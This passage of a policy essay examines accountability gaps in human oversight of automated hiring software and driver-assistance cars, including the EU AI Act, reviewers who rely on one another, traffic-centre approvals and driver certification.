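Licensing and prior approval are harder to replace. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Recruitment software is on the Act's high-risk list, but Farrag and Saber found nothing in it that classifies coding agents that way. The requirement also works only if organisations can carry it out, and practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) said that organisations can find it difficult to keep human oversight over every agent and every decision it makes.

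The more basic problem in hiring is that mistakes are nearly invisible. A manufacturer learns from a crash that something went wrong, but an employer never sees the good work that a rejected applicant would have done. Incident reporting can't help if nobody notices the mistakes. The employer could instead interview a random sample of applicants who scored below the pass mark, without telling the interviewers their scores. If many turned out to be suitable, somebody with the power to change the program would know that it was rejecting suitable people.

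### Can more oversight make things worse?

Nearly all these proposals add people, whether assessors, certifiers, remote supervisors or reviewers. Each could become another person whom the others rely on and later blame.

Adding reviewers may not improve safety if each relies on the others, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 20% of dangerous faults. Three such reviewers working independently would all miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time. But if each relaxes because of the other two and misses 60%, all three will miss 21.6%, slightly more than the single reviewer did. The organisation would then pay three times as much for review without improving safety, and would find it harder to assign blame.

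In a case from Calvert, Johnsen and George, an automated car is stuck behind double-parked vehicles and will not cross the solid centre line, so a traffic management centre gives it permission. If the car then hits a motorcyclist, the manufacturer can say that the centre approved the manoeuvre, and the centre can say that it relied on the car's sensors. Involving the centre is worthwhile only if its operator can see the oncoming lane, can refuse permission, and knows beforehand which part of the decision is theirs.

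Jarmak warns against spreading accountability so widely that no one is responsible for an action they have the power to stop. The workshop's proposal for certification after updates avoids this problem if the authority can hold an update back. If the authority only receives a file from the manufacturer, the manufacturer can use the certificate as an excuse, and the public gets little protection.

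Learning communities can't stop anything, so they shouldn't count as a safeguard. They could still reduce responsibility gaps, because a company that has heard about a fault from another member can no longer claim it didn't know. For the same reason, a company's lawyers may advise it not to join.

Continuous driver assessment is the riskiest of the three. It prevents some harm when a driver fails and the car locks the feature. But if she passes and later crashes, the manufacturer can point to her certificate, even though a short knowledge test is weak evidence of her attention. She would then get more of the blame without having any more control.

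For a Level 2 car, Jarmak's rule leaves two options. One is to repair the driver's role, but the limits of human vigilance make that difficult. The other is to move part of the responsibility to the manufacturer, which can change the software and restrict where it works. Manufacturers have a reason to prefer more driver training, since it costs them less and leaves the driver responsible.
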